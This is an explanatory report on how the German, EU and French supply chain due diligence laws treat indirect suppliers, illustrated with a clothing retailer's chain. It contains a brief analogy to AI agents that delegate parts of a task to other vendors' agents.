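# How German, EU and French Supply Chain Due Diligence Laws Treat Indirect Suppliers, and What Their Limits Suggest for Nested AI Agents

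## What do the three laws require, and who is an indirect supplier?

Supply chain due diligence laws require large companies to look for human rights abuse and environmental damage among their suppliers, and to act on what they find. France passed such a law in 2017 and Germany in 2021, and the European Union adopted a directive in 2024. All three can cover not only the businesses a company has contracts with, but also others it may never have dealt with. They differ in how far the duties extend and under what conditions.

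Suppose a German clothing retailer buys coats from a garment maker, which buys cloth from a mill, which buys cotton from farms. The retailer has a contract only with the garment maker, so any child labour on the farms would be three contracts away from it. The retailer may not know the mill's name, and once the mill has blended cotton from fifty farms, perhaps nobody can tell which farm's cotton went into which coat.

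### Tiers and the contract test

Supply chain managers count outward from the buyer in tiers. For a clothing retailer, the garment maker is tier one, the mill is tier two and the farm is tier three. Real chains also include spinners, dyers, cotton traders and agents, and the same firm can sit at several tiers at once, but the counting works the same way.

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz, LkSG), or the German Act, uses a coarser division. A direct supplier has a contract with the company itself. Everyone further up the chain is an indirect supplier, so the mill and the farm are in the same class, although the farm is a step further away. Under the government's guidance, CSR in Deutschland's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (2025), the contract is the only test. If the garment maker sells the retailer scarves that the mill weaves, the mill is an indirect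 supplier even if it ships them straight to the retailer's warehouse. But if the retailer signs its own contract with the mill for cloth, the mill is a direct supplier, even if it delivers the cloth to the garment maker.

A company could rearrange its contracts to exploit such a formal test, but the German Act has a rule against that. If a company structures a supplier relationship abusively, or sets up a sham transaction to escape its duties, the law treats the indirect supplier as a direct one. So if the retailer placed a shell company between itself and the garment maker for this purpose, the garment maker would still count as a direct supplier. An import agent with a real business of its own is harder to object to, and under the contract test its presence makes the garment maker a tier-two supplier.

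If the retailer buys the garment maker and exercises decisive influence over it, the factory stops being a supplier and becomes part of the retailer's "own business area", where the strictest duties apply. CSR in Deutschland interprets "necessary" in the statutory definition of the supply chain broadly enough to include office supplies, cleaning and catering, though it adds that a company can often deal with the risks there with little effort or disregard them.

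The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (the Directive) distinguishes direct from indirect partners in nearly the same way as the German law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines a direct business partner as one that has a commercial agreement with the company related to the company's operations, products or services. An indirect business partner has no such agreement but performs operations related to the company's operations, products or services. Both belong to the company's "chain of activities". Upstream, this chain includes the extraction and supply of raw materials, so it covers the farm. Downstream, it is narrower, covering a haulier that carries or stores coats on the retailer's behalf but not the customer who wears one. The German and EU laws differ more in what they require a company to do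 about its indirect partners.

### Due diligence, and where the idea comes from

These laws require a company to repeat a cycle of due diligence. The retailer adopts a policy that sets out what it expects of itself and its suppliers. It analyses which products, countries and suppliers make harm likely and how bad the harm would be. It takes preventive measures, such as contract terms, training, or changes to its own ordering habits. If it finds that harm has already happened, it must work to end it, and if it cannot do that soon, it needs a plan with a timetable. It runs a complaints procedure for workers and others to report problems. Then it monitors whether these steps worked and uses the results in its next risk analysis. The French law, which calls the duty "vigilance", requires a published plan with much the same steps: a map of risks, regular assessments of subsidiaries, subcontractors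 and suppliers, action to reduce the risks, an alert mechanism, and monitoring.

These duties require companies to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. Under the German Act, a company must do what is appropriate given its size, its business and its proximity to the supplier, and it may address the main risks first. CSR in Deutschland explains that the authorities cannot prosecute a company if a violation occurs despite its appropriate efforts.

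The cycle comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are not binding law. They sort a company's connection to harm into three kinds, and the expected response depends on the kind:

- A company *causes* harm when its own conduct produces it, as when the retailer locks its warehouse staff in overnight. It should stop and provide a remedy.
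- A company *contributes* to harm when it helps bring about what someone else does. If the retailer doubles an order and keeps the delivery date, and the garment maker responds with illegal overtime, the retailer has probably contributed. It should end its own part, help to remedy the damage, and press the garment maker to end the rest.
- Harm is directly *linked* to a company's products through a business relationship when the company has neither caused it nor contributed to it. Child labour on the cotton farm would normally be of this kind. The company should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but the Principles do not expect it to provide the remedy itself.

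In the Principles, leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of the party causing the harm. A retailer that buys 40 per cent of a garment maker's output has a lot of leverage over that maker, but very little over a farm whose cotton makes up a fraction of one coat in a hundred. A company without enough leverage should try to gain more, for example by acting together with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that leaving would do.

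The Guiding Principles cover business relationships with entities anywhere in the value chain, not only tier-one suppliers. They acknowledge that a company with thousands of suppliers cannot examine them all, and recommend starting with the areas where the risk of harm is greatest.

The German legislature took up the idea after voluntary measures fell short. Germany's National Action Plan of 2016, built on the Guiding Principles, set out the government's expectations, but a government survey in 2020 found that fewer than one in five companies with more than 500 employees in Germany met them. The German Act then graded a company's obligations by its ability to exert influence, with the strongest for its own business area, weaker ones for contractual partners and the weakest for indirect suppliers. The Act thus uses a contract as a proxy for leverage, which is reasonable on average but inaccurate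 in some cases. A retailer that tells its garment maker which mill to use, and takes most of that mill's cloth, has plenty of leverage over the mill without a contract. Conversely, a contract to buy a few tonnes of cotton directly from a global trading house gives a retailer almost no leverage over it.

### Who must comply, and what is in force

| | German Act | Directive | French law |
|---|---|---|---|
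| Date | Passed in 2021, applied since 1 January 2023 | Adopted 13 June 2024; Omnibus I narrowed it on 24 February 2026 | 27 March 2017 |
| Companies covered | Those with a seat or branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees there (3,000 in 2023) | EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over EUR 1.5 billion turnover; non-EU companies with over EUR 1.5 billion turnover in the EU | French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, subsidiaries included |
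| Enforcer | BAFA, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control | A supervisory authority in each member state | Civil courts; no dedicated authority |
| Basic duty toward indirect suppliers | Act on actual indications of a possible violation | Look where harm is most likely and most severe, at any tier | Cover suppliers and subcontractors in an established commercial relationship |
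| Status | In force; amending bill still without a final vote on 19 August 2026 | In force; member states must transpose it by 26 July 2028, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029 | In force; France must align it with the Directive by 26 July 2028 |

Because the laws have different thresholds, two competitors can have duties under different laws. If the retailer in the example has 6,000 employees, 4,000 of them in Germany, and a turnover of EUR 2 billion, the German Act applies to it now and the Directive will apply later. A competitor with 2,000 employees in Germany and a turnover of EUR 600 million has duties under the German Act but will have none under the Directive. The Directive as adopted in 2024 would have covered this competitor, because its thresholds were 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million. The French law applies to neither company, but it would apply to a retailer from Lyon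 with 5,000 employees in France at the head of the same chain.

Omnibus I, the amending directive of February 2026, set the Directive's current thresholds. A company must meet them for two financial years in a row before the duties begin. A separate rule covers some smaller franchise and licensing groups, those with more than EUR 75 million in royalties and EUR 275 million in turnover. The amended Directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to Initiative Lieferkettengesetz (2026), a campaign alliance that lobbied for the German Act.

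### The unfinished German amendment

The Bundestag, the German parliament, had not voted on the government's bill to amend the German Act when the broadcaster ZDF published ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* on 19 August 2026. The bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), had its first reading on 16 January 2026 and then went to committee.

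As drafted, the bill would leave the due diligence duties standing and remove much of what surrounds them. Companies would no longer report to BAFA, with effect back to 1 January 2023, though they would still have to keep internal records. The government put the saving at about EUR 4.1 million a year across some 5,200 companies, or roughly EUR 800 each. Fines would remain for four failures:

- not taking preventive measures
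- not taking remedial measures
- having no plan, or not carrying out the plan, to end or reduce a violation that the company cannot stop soon
- having no complaints procedure

The first three would count only where the risk concerns human rights, so a purely environmental failure would carry no fine. Failing to carry out the risk analysis at all would also carry no fine. A missing plan for an indirect supplier could still be fined, but the bill, like the present Act, reserves the heaviest, turnover-based fines for failures involving a company's own operations or direct suppliers, including a missing plan for a direct supplier.

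BAFA already works largely as if the bill were law. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the economics ministry instructed BAFA on 26 September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations, and that the online reporting form was taken offline on 7 November. In taz's *Pflichten für Unternehmen*, a ministry spokesman defended the instruction as a use of the discretion that the existing law allows. In the summer of 2026, the law still required companies to report, but they had nowhere to submit their reports.

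The amendment was meant only to bridge the gap until Germany transposed the Directive, and transposition may now overtake it. In autumn 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, asked the government to narrow the German Act's scope to the Directive's immediately, but the government refused. In July 2026 the governing parties agreed to transpose the Directive in the autumn, one to one according to taz's *Reformpaket der Koalition*. The newspaper expected this to leave about 150 German companies with duties, around a tenth of those the German Act once covered. The share is closer to 3 per cent when measured against the bill's figure of 5,200, which includes nearly 3,000 foreign companies with only a branch in Germany.

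Whether Germany may cut back this far is in dispute. Article 1(2) of the Directive says that the Directive may not be used as grounds for lowering the protection that national law already gives. In *Implementation of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a memorandum for the same campaign alliance, the lawyer Robert Grabosch (2026) bases his objection on this ban on regression and on limits in international law. But Omnibus I added a second sentence to the article, which lets member states adjust existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to align them with the Directive. That seems to answer the objection from EU law directly, so the objection now depends heavily on Grabosch's further claim that there is a considerable chance Omnibus I is itself partly unlawful and that a court could declare it void. That claim is one lawyer's forecast, written for a client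 with a stake in the outcome.

Transposition would also extend some duties of the companies that remain in scope. Taylor Wessing, which advises companies, notes that the Directive requires them to examine their deeper supply chains for risk, whereas the German Act limits the standard risk analysis to direct suppliers. The retailer with 6,000 employees would have to look more closely at the mill and the farm than it does now, while its smaller competitor would have no statutory duty to look at either.

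The same question has begun to arise about AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a goal with some independence. The operator, the person or organisation that sets the first agent to work, can see that agent and usually has a contract with its vendor. That agent may delegate part of the task to another vendor's agent, which may delegate part of it in turn, and the operator often cannot see these later agents or learn that they took part. If the retailer uses an agent to book freight for its coats, and that agent brings in a second one to handle customs forms, the retailer's relationship to the second agent is about as indirect as its relationship to the mill.

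## When must a company look past its direct suppliers under German law?

The German Act requires the coat retailer to check for risks every year only in its own business and at its direct suppliers, here the garment maker. It must look further up the chain, to suppliers such as the mill and the cotton farms, if the risks change markedly, for instance because it starts selling a new kind of product. It must also do so if it has information suggesting that a violation at an indirect supplier may be possible. The Act calls such information "substantiated knowledge", and most of the difficulty with indirect suppliers is in deciding when a company has it.

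### The yearly analysis

Section 5 of the Bundestag's *Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2021, English translation) requires a company to identify each year the human rights and environmental risks in its own business area and at its direct suppliers. The company must then weigh and rank these risks and report the results to the relevant decision-makers, such as the board or the purchasing department.

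BAFA published guidance on this analysis in August 2022. CMS's *German Supply Chain Act* (2022), a law firm's commentary on the guidance, describes a method in which the company starts with the abstract risks of a country or industry, then looks for specific risks at particular suppliers. The retailer might first note that factories in the garment maker's country have a poor record on fire safety, then find out whether this factory keeps its exits unlocked. BAFA also runs a database of risks by sector, country and raw material. According to BAFA's *Guidances*, only BAFA can use the database, but it publishes an overview of the sources, so the retailer can look up many of the same indices.

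The restriction to direct suppliers applies only to the yearly analysis. According to CSR in Deutschland, a company's risk management as a whole must be able to prevent the priority risks that the company has caused or contributed to anywhere in the chain. A company may discover such risks while meeting the Act's other requirements, such as writing its policy statement or improving its purchasing practices. If the retailer's buyers learn while reviewing delivery times that the mill's dyers work without gloves or masks, and the risk ranks as a priority, the retailer's preventive measures must cover the mill too.

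### When the risks change

Section 5(4) requires an additional, ad hoc analysis when a company must expect the risks in its supply chain to change or expand significantly. The Act's examples are new products, projects and fields of business. Suppose the retailer starts selling leather jackets, which the garment maker sews on its existing machines. This changes little at the garment maker but adds risks at the tannery, where workers handle toxic chemicals. In the view of BAFA and CSR in Deutschland, the retailer must then analyse the tannery, even though it has no contract with the tannery and has heard of no problems there.

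CMS rejects this view, though it notes that legal commentators disagree. Its main argument is that, under the wording of section 5, the analysis covers only the company's own business area and its direct suppliers. Section 5(4) does mention the "supply chain", which by definition includes indirect suppliers, but CMS reads the term as describing where the change in risk may occur, not where the company has to look. CMS also relies on section 9(3), which covers substantiated knowledge. That provision refers to paragraphs 1 to 3 of section 5 but not to paragraph 4, so CMS infers that only substantiated knowledge can trigger an analysis of indirect suppliers. The firm adds that this was the compromise behind the Act, and that a company with thousands of indirect suppliers cannot review them all whenever its business changes.

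The textual argument has some force, but it leads to an odd result. The tannery would trigger an extra analysis, yet the retailer would examine only the garment maker, where nothing has changed. The missing reference to paragraph 4 is weak evidence, since that paragraph deals with timing and section 9(3) has its own timing rule. CSR in Deutschland also limits the burden by including indirect suppliers only where the obviously new or significantly changed risks lie with them, so the retailer would have to examine its leather supply chain but not its cotton one.

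The disagreement probably has little effect on fines. Section 24 allows a fine for failing to carry out the analysis under section 5(1), first sentence, or section 9(3). The first mentions only the company's own business and direct suppliers, and the second requires substantiated knowledge. A retailer that ignored the tannery with no information about it would seem to fall under neither. BAFA could still order the retailer to do the analysis, but the retailer could challenge the order in court, where BAFA's guidance is not binding.

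In many cases both routes apply to the same supplier. If the trade press has reported for years on poisoning in the tannery's district, the retailer may well have substantiated knowledge as well as a changed risk situation. The ad hoc analysis can also produce substantiated knowledge. If the retailer looks into the tannery because of the new jackets and finds signs of a violation, section 9(3) applies from then on. BAFA's reading therefore makes the most difference for new products whose deeper tiers nobody has reported on. Neither route covers an old, unchanged chain about which the company has heard nothing, so companies may have a reason not to ask about such chains.

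### What counts as substantiated knowledge

Section 9(3) defines substantiated knowledge as actual indications suggesting that a violation at an indirect supplier "may be possible". This is a lower threshold than the Act's definition of a human rights risk, which requires a "sufficient probability" of an imminent violation. The duty to analyse therefore begins before the company knows whether there is a risk in the legal sense.

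The Act allows the labour ministry to regulate the details by statutory instrument, but in November 2025 the government had no plans to do so. The working test comes from the government's FAQ, published by CSR in Deutschland. The FAQ is official guidance, and a court could read the Act differently.

Under this test, an indication must contain at least a core of fact that someone could verify, so opinions and rumours do not count. "The mill keeps its workers' passports in the office safe" meets this requirement even if it turns out to be false, because an inspector could look in the safe. A claim such as "Textile mills exploit people" has no verifiable core.

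A likelihood below 50 per cent that a violation occurred is enough to require an analysis, and the information does not have to show by itself that the violation happened at a particular supplier. If a company had to wait for proof, it could begin its analysis only after most of the facts were known.

The information must also have reached the company's sphere of control, so that the company can readily notice it. A complaint in the company's inbox meets this condition, apparently even if nobody has opened it. BAFA's statutory guidance also meets it, because the government expects human rights officers to take note when BAFA publishes it. Media reports, NGO reports and online posts count if someone has sent them to the company or if they are common knowledge in the industry. The more widely information from an industry initiative's case lists or databases has spread in the industry, the more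 readily BAFA can assume that the company has it. Companies therefore have no general duty to search for problems at indirect suppliers, but they cannot ignore what is common knowledge in their industry.

It must also be possible to locate the risk in the company's own supply chain with reasonable effort, using methods that the industry recognises. The more specific the suspicion, the more effort the company has to make. In effect, the company must make some inquiries before its duties under section 9(3) formally begin. If one email to the garment maker would reveal which mill wove the cloth, a retailer that never sent it can hardly argue that it was unable to trace the risk.

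A company has substantiated knowledge if a hypothetical employee would consider an actual or imminent violation in the supply chain possible. This employee has average experience and understanding and is responsible for due diligence in a company that has organised its risk management as the Act requires. What the retailer's real compliance officer thought is not decisive. The retailer would still have substantiated knowledge if she had no time to read the complaints, or if she dismissed a credible warning because she had never heard of the region.

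Lawyers disagree about how specific the information has to be. According to CSR in Deutschland, indications may include reports of a poor human rights situation in a producing region, or the mere fact that a supplier belongs to a high-risk sector. Werner, in *Von UN-Bericht zur Unternehmenspflicht*, a briefing on the website of the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds the same approach in the explanatory memorandum to the Act, but still considers a concrete connection necessary. If belonging to a high-risk sector were enough, every clothing retailer would have substantiated knowledge about every cotton farm that might supply it, and the distinction between direct and indirect suppliers would lose most of its effect. The requirement that the company can trace the risk to its own supply chain partly prevents this, because a report on child labour in one cotton region then counts only for retailers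 that can connect their coats with that region.

### Whose knowledge counts

A company can know something only through the people who work for it, so CSR in Deutschland applies two legal principles, knowledge attribution and knowledge aggregation within the group, though it gives no examples. It adds that companies must organise themselves to process information efficiently.

Attribution means that the law treats what certain people in a company know as the company's own knowledge. If one of the retailer's buyers visits the mill and sees twelve-year-olds working at the looms, the law would ordinarily treat the retailer as knowing this, even if the buyer never tells head office.

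Aggregation means combining what different people or companies know. Suppose staff at the retailer's purchasing subsidiary in Hong Kong have seen the mill's address on a shipping document. The compliance department in Germany has a report about forced labour in that town but has never heard of the mill. Neither office has enough information to suspect the mill, but together they do. Two provisions of the Act make it harder for the retailer to use the gap between the offices as an excuse. Senior management must inform itself about the human rights officer's work at least once a year, and the results of risk analyses must go to the relevant decision-makers.

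It is fairly clear that the subsidiary's suppliers fall under the retailer's duties if the retailer exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary. The British Coffee Association's *Guidance on German Due Diligence Legislation* (2022), a machine translation of BAFA's guidance on risk analysis, confirms this for the supply chains of controlled group companies. If the Hong Kong subsidiary had its own contract with the mill, the yearly risk analysis would presumably cover the mill regardless of what the retailer knew.

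Aggregating knowledge is harder to justify between affiliated companies that run themselves independently. In principle, each must fulfil its duties separately, and the retailer cannot easily find out what the other company knows. A similar problem arises for the German subsidiary of a foreign group. CSR in Deutschland states that the subsidiary need not take the foreign parent's activities into account unless the parent supplies it, but does not say whether the parent's knowledge counts.

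### What the company must then do

Once a company has substantiated knowledge, section 9(3) requires it to act without undue delay. It must:

- analyse the risks at the indirect supplier, and weigh and rank them as in the yearly analysis
- take appropriate preventive measures towards the party responsible, such as inspections, help with avoiding the risk, or carrying out an industry initiative to which the company belongs
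- draw up and carry out a plan to prevent, end or reduce the violation
- update its policy statement, if necessary

The retailer has no contract with the mill, so it will usually have to work through the garment maker, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024) notes in a presentation on the Act.

These duties are lighter than those towards a direct supplier. If the garment maker locks its fire doors during the night shift, section 7 requires the retailer to take remedial action, and to draw up a plan with a concrete timetable if it cannot end the violation in the foreseeable future. For the mill, section 9(3) requires a plan but does not mention a timetable. The fines differ too. The maximum is EUR 500,000 for failing to analyse an indirect supplier and EUR 800,000 for having no plan. For companies, these amounts are ten times higher because the Act refers to the general law on administrative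 offences. The Act provides no separate fine for failing to take preventive measures at an indirect supplier. A failure at an indirect supplier also cannot trigger the turnover-based fine, which can reach 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

These amounts have little practical effect for now. ZDFheute's *Reiche bremst Lieferkettengesetz aus* (2026) reported in August that the authorities were hardly checking compliance.

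A company must do what is appropriate, which depends on four criteria in section 3(2): the nature and extent of its business, its ability to influence the party directly responsible, the severity, reversibility and probability of the violation, and its own causal contribution. These criteria can conflict. A fatal fire behind locked doors is severe and irreversible, which calls for a strong response, but a retailer that buys 1 per cent of the mill's cloth has little influence there. BAFA must allow companies wide discretion in such cases. It reviews whether the decision was appropriate when the company made it, and expects the company to explain its reasoning plausibly.

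According to CSR in Deutschland, companies only have to address risks that they have caused or contributed to. A company contributes if the risk would not have arisen, or would not have become worse, without its action. In CSR in Deutschland's example, several companies order from the same factory, and each counts as contributing.

The example fits the definition poorly. If twenty brands buy from the mill and one leaves, the mill will probably go on locking its doors, so no single brand's orders are necessary for the danger. Perhaps the idea is that the orders together keep the mill running, and that no buyer should escape responsibility by pointing to the other nineteen. This reasoning applies less clearly to the cotton farms, whose output goes to traders and then into a world market. A retailer could plausibly argue that its coats make no difference to whether children pick the cotton.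 Under the UN Guiding Principles, it should still try to reduce the harm because the harm is linked to its products. On CSR in Deutschland's reading of the German Act, a retailer that has made no causal contribution has no such duty. This may be where the Act departs furthest from the Guiding Principles, on which the legislature modelled it.

### Sham direct suppliers

Under the second sentence of section 5(1), which guards against sham arrangements, a garment maker behind a shell company still counts as a direct supplier. The German text, the Bundestag's *Gesetz über die unternehmerischen Sorgfaltspflichten zur Vermeidung von Menschenrechtsverletzungen in Lieferketten* (2021), has *missbräuchlich* ("abusive") where the translation has "improper".

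The retailer must therefore keep the garment maker in its yearly analysis. Section 7(1) also applies the rule to remedial action. If the retailer finds a violation at the garment maker, it must respond as it would for any other direct supplier or risk the turnover-based fine.

Since the rule concerns abuse and circumvention, BAFA would need evidence of the arrangement's purpose. It would have a good case if the intermediary had no staff or stock, appeared shortly after the Bundestag passed the Act, and left the retailer's buyers to negotiate prices with the garment maker as before. Its case would be much weaker if the intermediary were an import agent that found factories, checked quality and bore the loss on unsold goods. The rule reclassifies only the supplier behind the sham, so the garment maker becomes a direct supplier again while the mill remains indirect. The retailer has to analyse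 the mill only if it has substantiated knowledge or its risk situation changes.

### Three signals about the mill

Suppose the mill locks its fire exits during the night shift. Whether the retailer must act depends on what information it receives and in what form.

An anonymous post on a workers' forum claims that "the mills weaving for German coat brands lock people in at night". The retailer has no duty under section 9(3), because the post gives no name, place or date that would let the retailer verify the claim or connect it with its own cloth. The post also does not reach the retailer's sphere of control unless somebody forwards it or it becomes common knowledge in the industry.

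Some anonymous posts would lead to a different result. Suppose the author adds a photograph of a padlocked exit with the mill's name on the wall beside it, and a customer emails the link to the retailer. The retailer has now received a fact that an inspector could check, and an average due diligence employee would consider a violation possible. If the retailer can establish with reasonable effort that the mill weaves its cloth, the retailer has substantiated knowledge, even though nobody knows who wrote the post.

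An NGO report on the mill's region is harder to assess. Suppose the NGO visited 120 mills in the district and found locked exits at 30, but does not name any mills. The report has a verifiable core, and if the trade press has covered it widely, the retailer cannot claim to have missed it. If nothing distinguishes the retailer's mill from the others, there is roughly a one in four chance that it locks its exits, which is likely enough for the official test. The report must also be connected to the retailer's own chain. If the retailer already knows that its mill is in the district, it has to start its analysis. If it does not know which mill weaves its cloth, it can begin by asking the garment maker. Even on Werner's stricter view, a mill in the district that demonstrably supplies the retailer would arguably provide the concrete connection.

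The garment maker might refuse to answer, or might buy its cloth each month from whichever mill is cheapest. Findings this specific would justify a second request or a check of shipping records, whereas a vague report about a whole country probably would not. If the retailer still cannot identify the mill after reasonable attempts, it has complied with the Act, because the Act requires effort, not success. If a similar report described child labour at cotton farms, the retailer might trace its cloth to the region but not to a farm, because the mill blends cotton from fifty farms. It could still join an industry initiative for that region, one of the preventive measures that section 9(3) mentions.

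A complaint that names the mill leaves much less room for doubt. Suppose a weaver reports through the retailer's complaints procedure, which must also accept reports about indirect suppliers, that a supervisor padlocks the east exit at ten every night. The retailer now has a claim it can check. The staff who run the procedure must confirm receipt and discuss the facts with her. The retailer must act even if they are not yet convinced, as long as a violation is possible and it can confirm with the garment maker that the mill belongs to its supply chain.

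The retailer then has to analyse the risk, and locked exits would rank high because people could die. Its next step depends largely on its influence over the mill. If it buys 60 per cent of the mill's cloth, it could arrange an inspection with the garment maker, insist on doors that open from the inside, and perhaps pay part of the cost. If it buys 1 per cent, a written demand through the garment maker and a joint approach with other buyers may be all it can reasonably do. If an inspection shows that the exit opens from the inside, the retailer records the finding and has nothing to end or reduce.

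The complaint also affects the garment maker, because section 5(4) requires companies to consider findings from complaints in their risk analyses. Under the Act, a company should obtain a contractual promise from its direct suppliers to address the company's human rights expectations further up the chain. If the garment maker made this promise but never raised fire safety with the mill, the retailer has reason to rate the garment maker as a higher risk in its next yearly analysis.

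## How did the EU come to follow risk instead of tiers?

Under the Directive, a company must look for harm where it is most likely and most severe, at any depth of its chain, even if nobody has complained. EU legislators took four years to settle on this rule. They started with a test of how lasting a business relationship was, which they later dropped, and in 2025 they nearly adopted a trigger much like Germany's "substantiated knowledge".

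### Lasting relationships, then the whole chain

The European Commission's first proposal, of February 2022, covered only "established business relationships", a term that resembles the French one. Such a relationship could be direct or indirect, but it had to be lasting, or expected to last, given its intensity or duration. It also could not be a negligible or merely ancillary part of the company's value chain.

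If this had become law, the coat retailer would have had duties concerning the mill, provided the garment maker had bought its cloth there for years. The cotton farms, where child labour is most likely in this chain, would probably have fallen outside. The mill may buy its cotton from whichever trader is cheapest that month, so no single farm has a lasting link to the coats. A retailer could also have reduced its duties by changing suppliers often.

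The Directive that Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2024 has no such condition. Its duties cover the whole "chain of activities" and both direct and indirect business partners. Neither definition mentions how long a relationship has lasted or how many contracts separate the company from the partner, and Omnibus I later left both unchanged. Article 8 of the 2024 text required a company to map the general areas where harm was most likely and most severe, and then to assess those areas in depth, so a company could give a cotton region the highest priority and the garment maker the lowest.

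### "Plausible information"

Eight months after the Directive was adopted, and before any company had to comply, the Commission proposed limiting the in-depth assessment to direct partners. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites energy prices since Russia's attack on Ukraine, rising trade tensions, and Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies while keeping the Directive's objectives.

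*Omnibus I* (Hoffmann and Kullas 2025), a paper for the German think tank cep, explains how the limit would have worked. A company would still have had to map the general areas of risk across its whole chain, but it would have had to assess in depth only its own operations, its subsidiaries and its direct partners. It would have had to assess an indirect partner in depth in two cases. The first was if an artificial arrangement hid what was really a direct relationship, much like the sham supplier in German law. The second was if "plausible information" suggested that harm had arisen, or might arise, at the indirect partner. The Commission meant objective information that the company could conclude was reasonably likely to be true. This could be a complaint, a credible report by the media or an NGO, or recurring problems at certain locations.

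The Commission said that this would bring the Directive closer to the German Act, but the two tests measure slightly different things. Under the German test, it is enough that a violation may be possible. The Commission's test began with how likely the information was to be true. The NGO report that found locked fire exits at a quarter of the mills in a district may well be accurate, and so plausible. But the proposal did not specify whether a one in four chance "suggests" harm at the retailer's own mill.

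The mapping step would have caused a further problem. If the retailer's own map showed that weaving in that district was among the most dangerous parts of its chain, the retailer would have had information about recurring problems at a certain location. The Commission had listed that as an example of plausible information. On that reading, the map would have brought back the tiers that the limit was meant to exclude.

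The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft negotiating mandate of 21 June 2025, avoided this by restricting the search for risky areas to direct partners as well. However, its knowledge requirements went further than the Commission's. Companies would have had to identify their indirect partners from reasonably available information. They would also have had to assess an indirect partner in depth if they had, or could reasonably be expected to know of, "objective and verifiable information" suggesting harm there. The draft's listed sources include academic indices, NGO studies and the grievances of local communities, and its examples of such information include recurring problems in the company's sector. A clothing retailer could hardly claim not to know about child labour in cotton growing, so the Council's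 exception might have required much of the scrutiny of indirect partners that its rule excluded.

### The dispute over tier one

The case for the limit was mainly practical. Hoffmann and Kullas argue that companies often cannot scrutinise a long, opaque chain from end to end, and presume that most would have concentrated on their direct partners anyway under the 2024 text. In its draft, the Council likewise refers to reducing burdens and achieving the Directive's aims more proportionately.

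Hoffmann and Kullas welcomed the idea but doubted that it would save much. It was unclear when information was "plausible" or a media report "credible", and whether a company in court would have to prove that information had not been plausible. They expected worried companies to assess indirect partners just in case, and the work of finding harm deep in the chain to pass increasingly to human rights and environmental organisations.

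The consultancy Control Risks opposed the limit in *EU Omnibus proposal risks stoking regulatory uncertainty*, arguing that the most severe harm occurs beyond direct suppliers and that it is poor business management to look upstream only after somebody has raised a problem. Control Risks advises companies on risk, so it stands to gain from proactive checks. *EU Omnibus* (Schönfelder, Tallbo and colleagues, 2025), written by practitioners who help companies with due diligence and signed by thirteen more, warned that the Commission's package would disrupt procedures companies already had in place. The version on a university blog, NOVA BHRE's *Omnibus I*, recommends coherent, risk-based rules with shared guidance and tools.

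Businesses were divided. A joint statement by business organisations, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major business organisations call for EU Commission to not weaken CSRD*, asked the Commission not to weaken the due diligence text, citing legal certainty and fair competition. These are reasons not to reopen the Directive at all, and they apply to the tier limit only as one change among many.

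The practical argument has a weakness, because the 2024 Directive required companies only to map their chains roughly and then look closely at the worst parts. In its memorandum, the Commission describes that text as risk-based and says companies need only take measures reasonably available to them. Much of the cost that smaller firms complained about probably came from long questionnaires that large customers send to all their suppliers regardless of risk. A tier-one limit would have done little to reduce these, since direct suppliers are the easiest to send them to.

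Parliament's negotiating position of November 2025 contained no tier limit. To reduce the burden of due diligence, it called for companies to rely on information they could already get and ask smaller partners for more only as a last resort. The final text takes much the same approach.

### Scoping

*Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text of Omnibus I, divides the search for harm into two steps. In the first, a scoping exercise, the company identifies general areas in its own operations, its subsidiaries and its chain of activities where harm is most likely to occur and to be most severe. An area might be cotton growing in a given region or weaving in a given district. Companies do not have to go through their partners one by one.

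Companies must base scoping solely on reasonably available information. This generally rules out sending questions to business partners, although companies have some latitude in judging what is reasonably available. The coat retailer could use its own order records, public statistics on child labour, accident figures for textile factories, and the trade press. The Commission must publish guidelines on scoping by 26 July 2027, two years before companies have to comply.

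The company must weigh several risk factors, which fall under three headings in the amended Article 8:

- the business partner, for instance whether the Directive or a comparable law applies to it
- geography and context, for instance how well the authorities enforce the law against the harm in question
- the sector, the business operations, and the products or services

The first factor tends to direct attention up the chain. A garment maker, a mill and a farm in a country without a due diligence law all count as partners not covered by one, and a German haulier of similar size usually does too. But combined with weak law enforcement, this factor points more strongly to the foreign factories and farms than to the haulier.

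The final text omits the Council's proposal for a separate duty to identify indirect partners, so a retailer that has never asked where its cotton comes from can start scoping with only "cotton, origin unknown". But cotton growing is a high-risk activity in many countries, so a sensible scoping exercise would still put cotton among the areas for closer study, and the retailer would then have to find out where its own cotton is grown. Until the guidelines exist, it is hard to predict whether supervisors will insist on this.

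### In-depth assessment

The second step is an in-depth assessment of the areas identified during scoping. To decide what to tackle first and what to do, the company needs accurate and reliable information about the nature, extent, causes, severity and likelihood of the harm.

At this stage the company may ask business partners only for information that it needs. If a partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask only when it cannot reasonably get the information by other means. Most mills and nearly all farms are smaller than that, so a retailer must usually check independent reports, industry initiatives, databases and its own files before it writes to them. The company does not have to request information from anyone in areas that scoping has not singled out.

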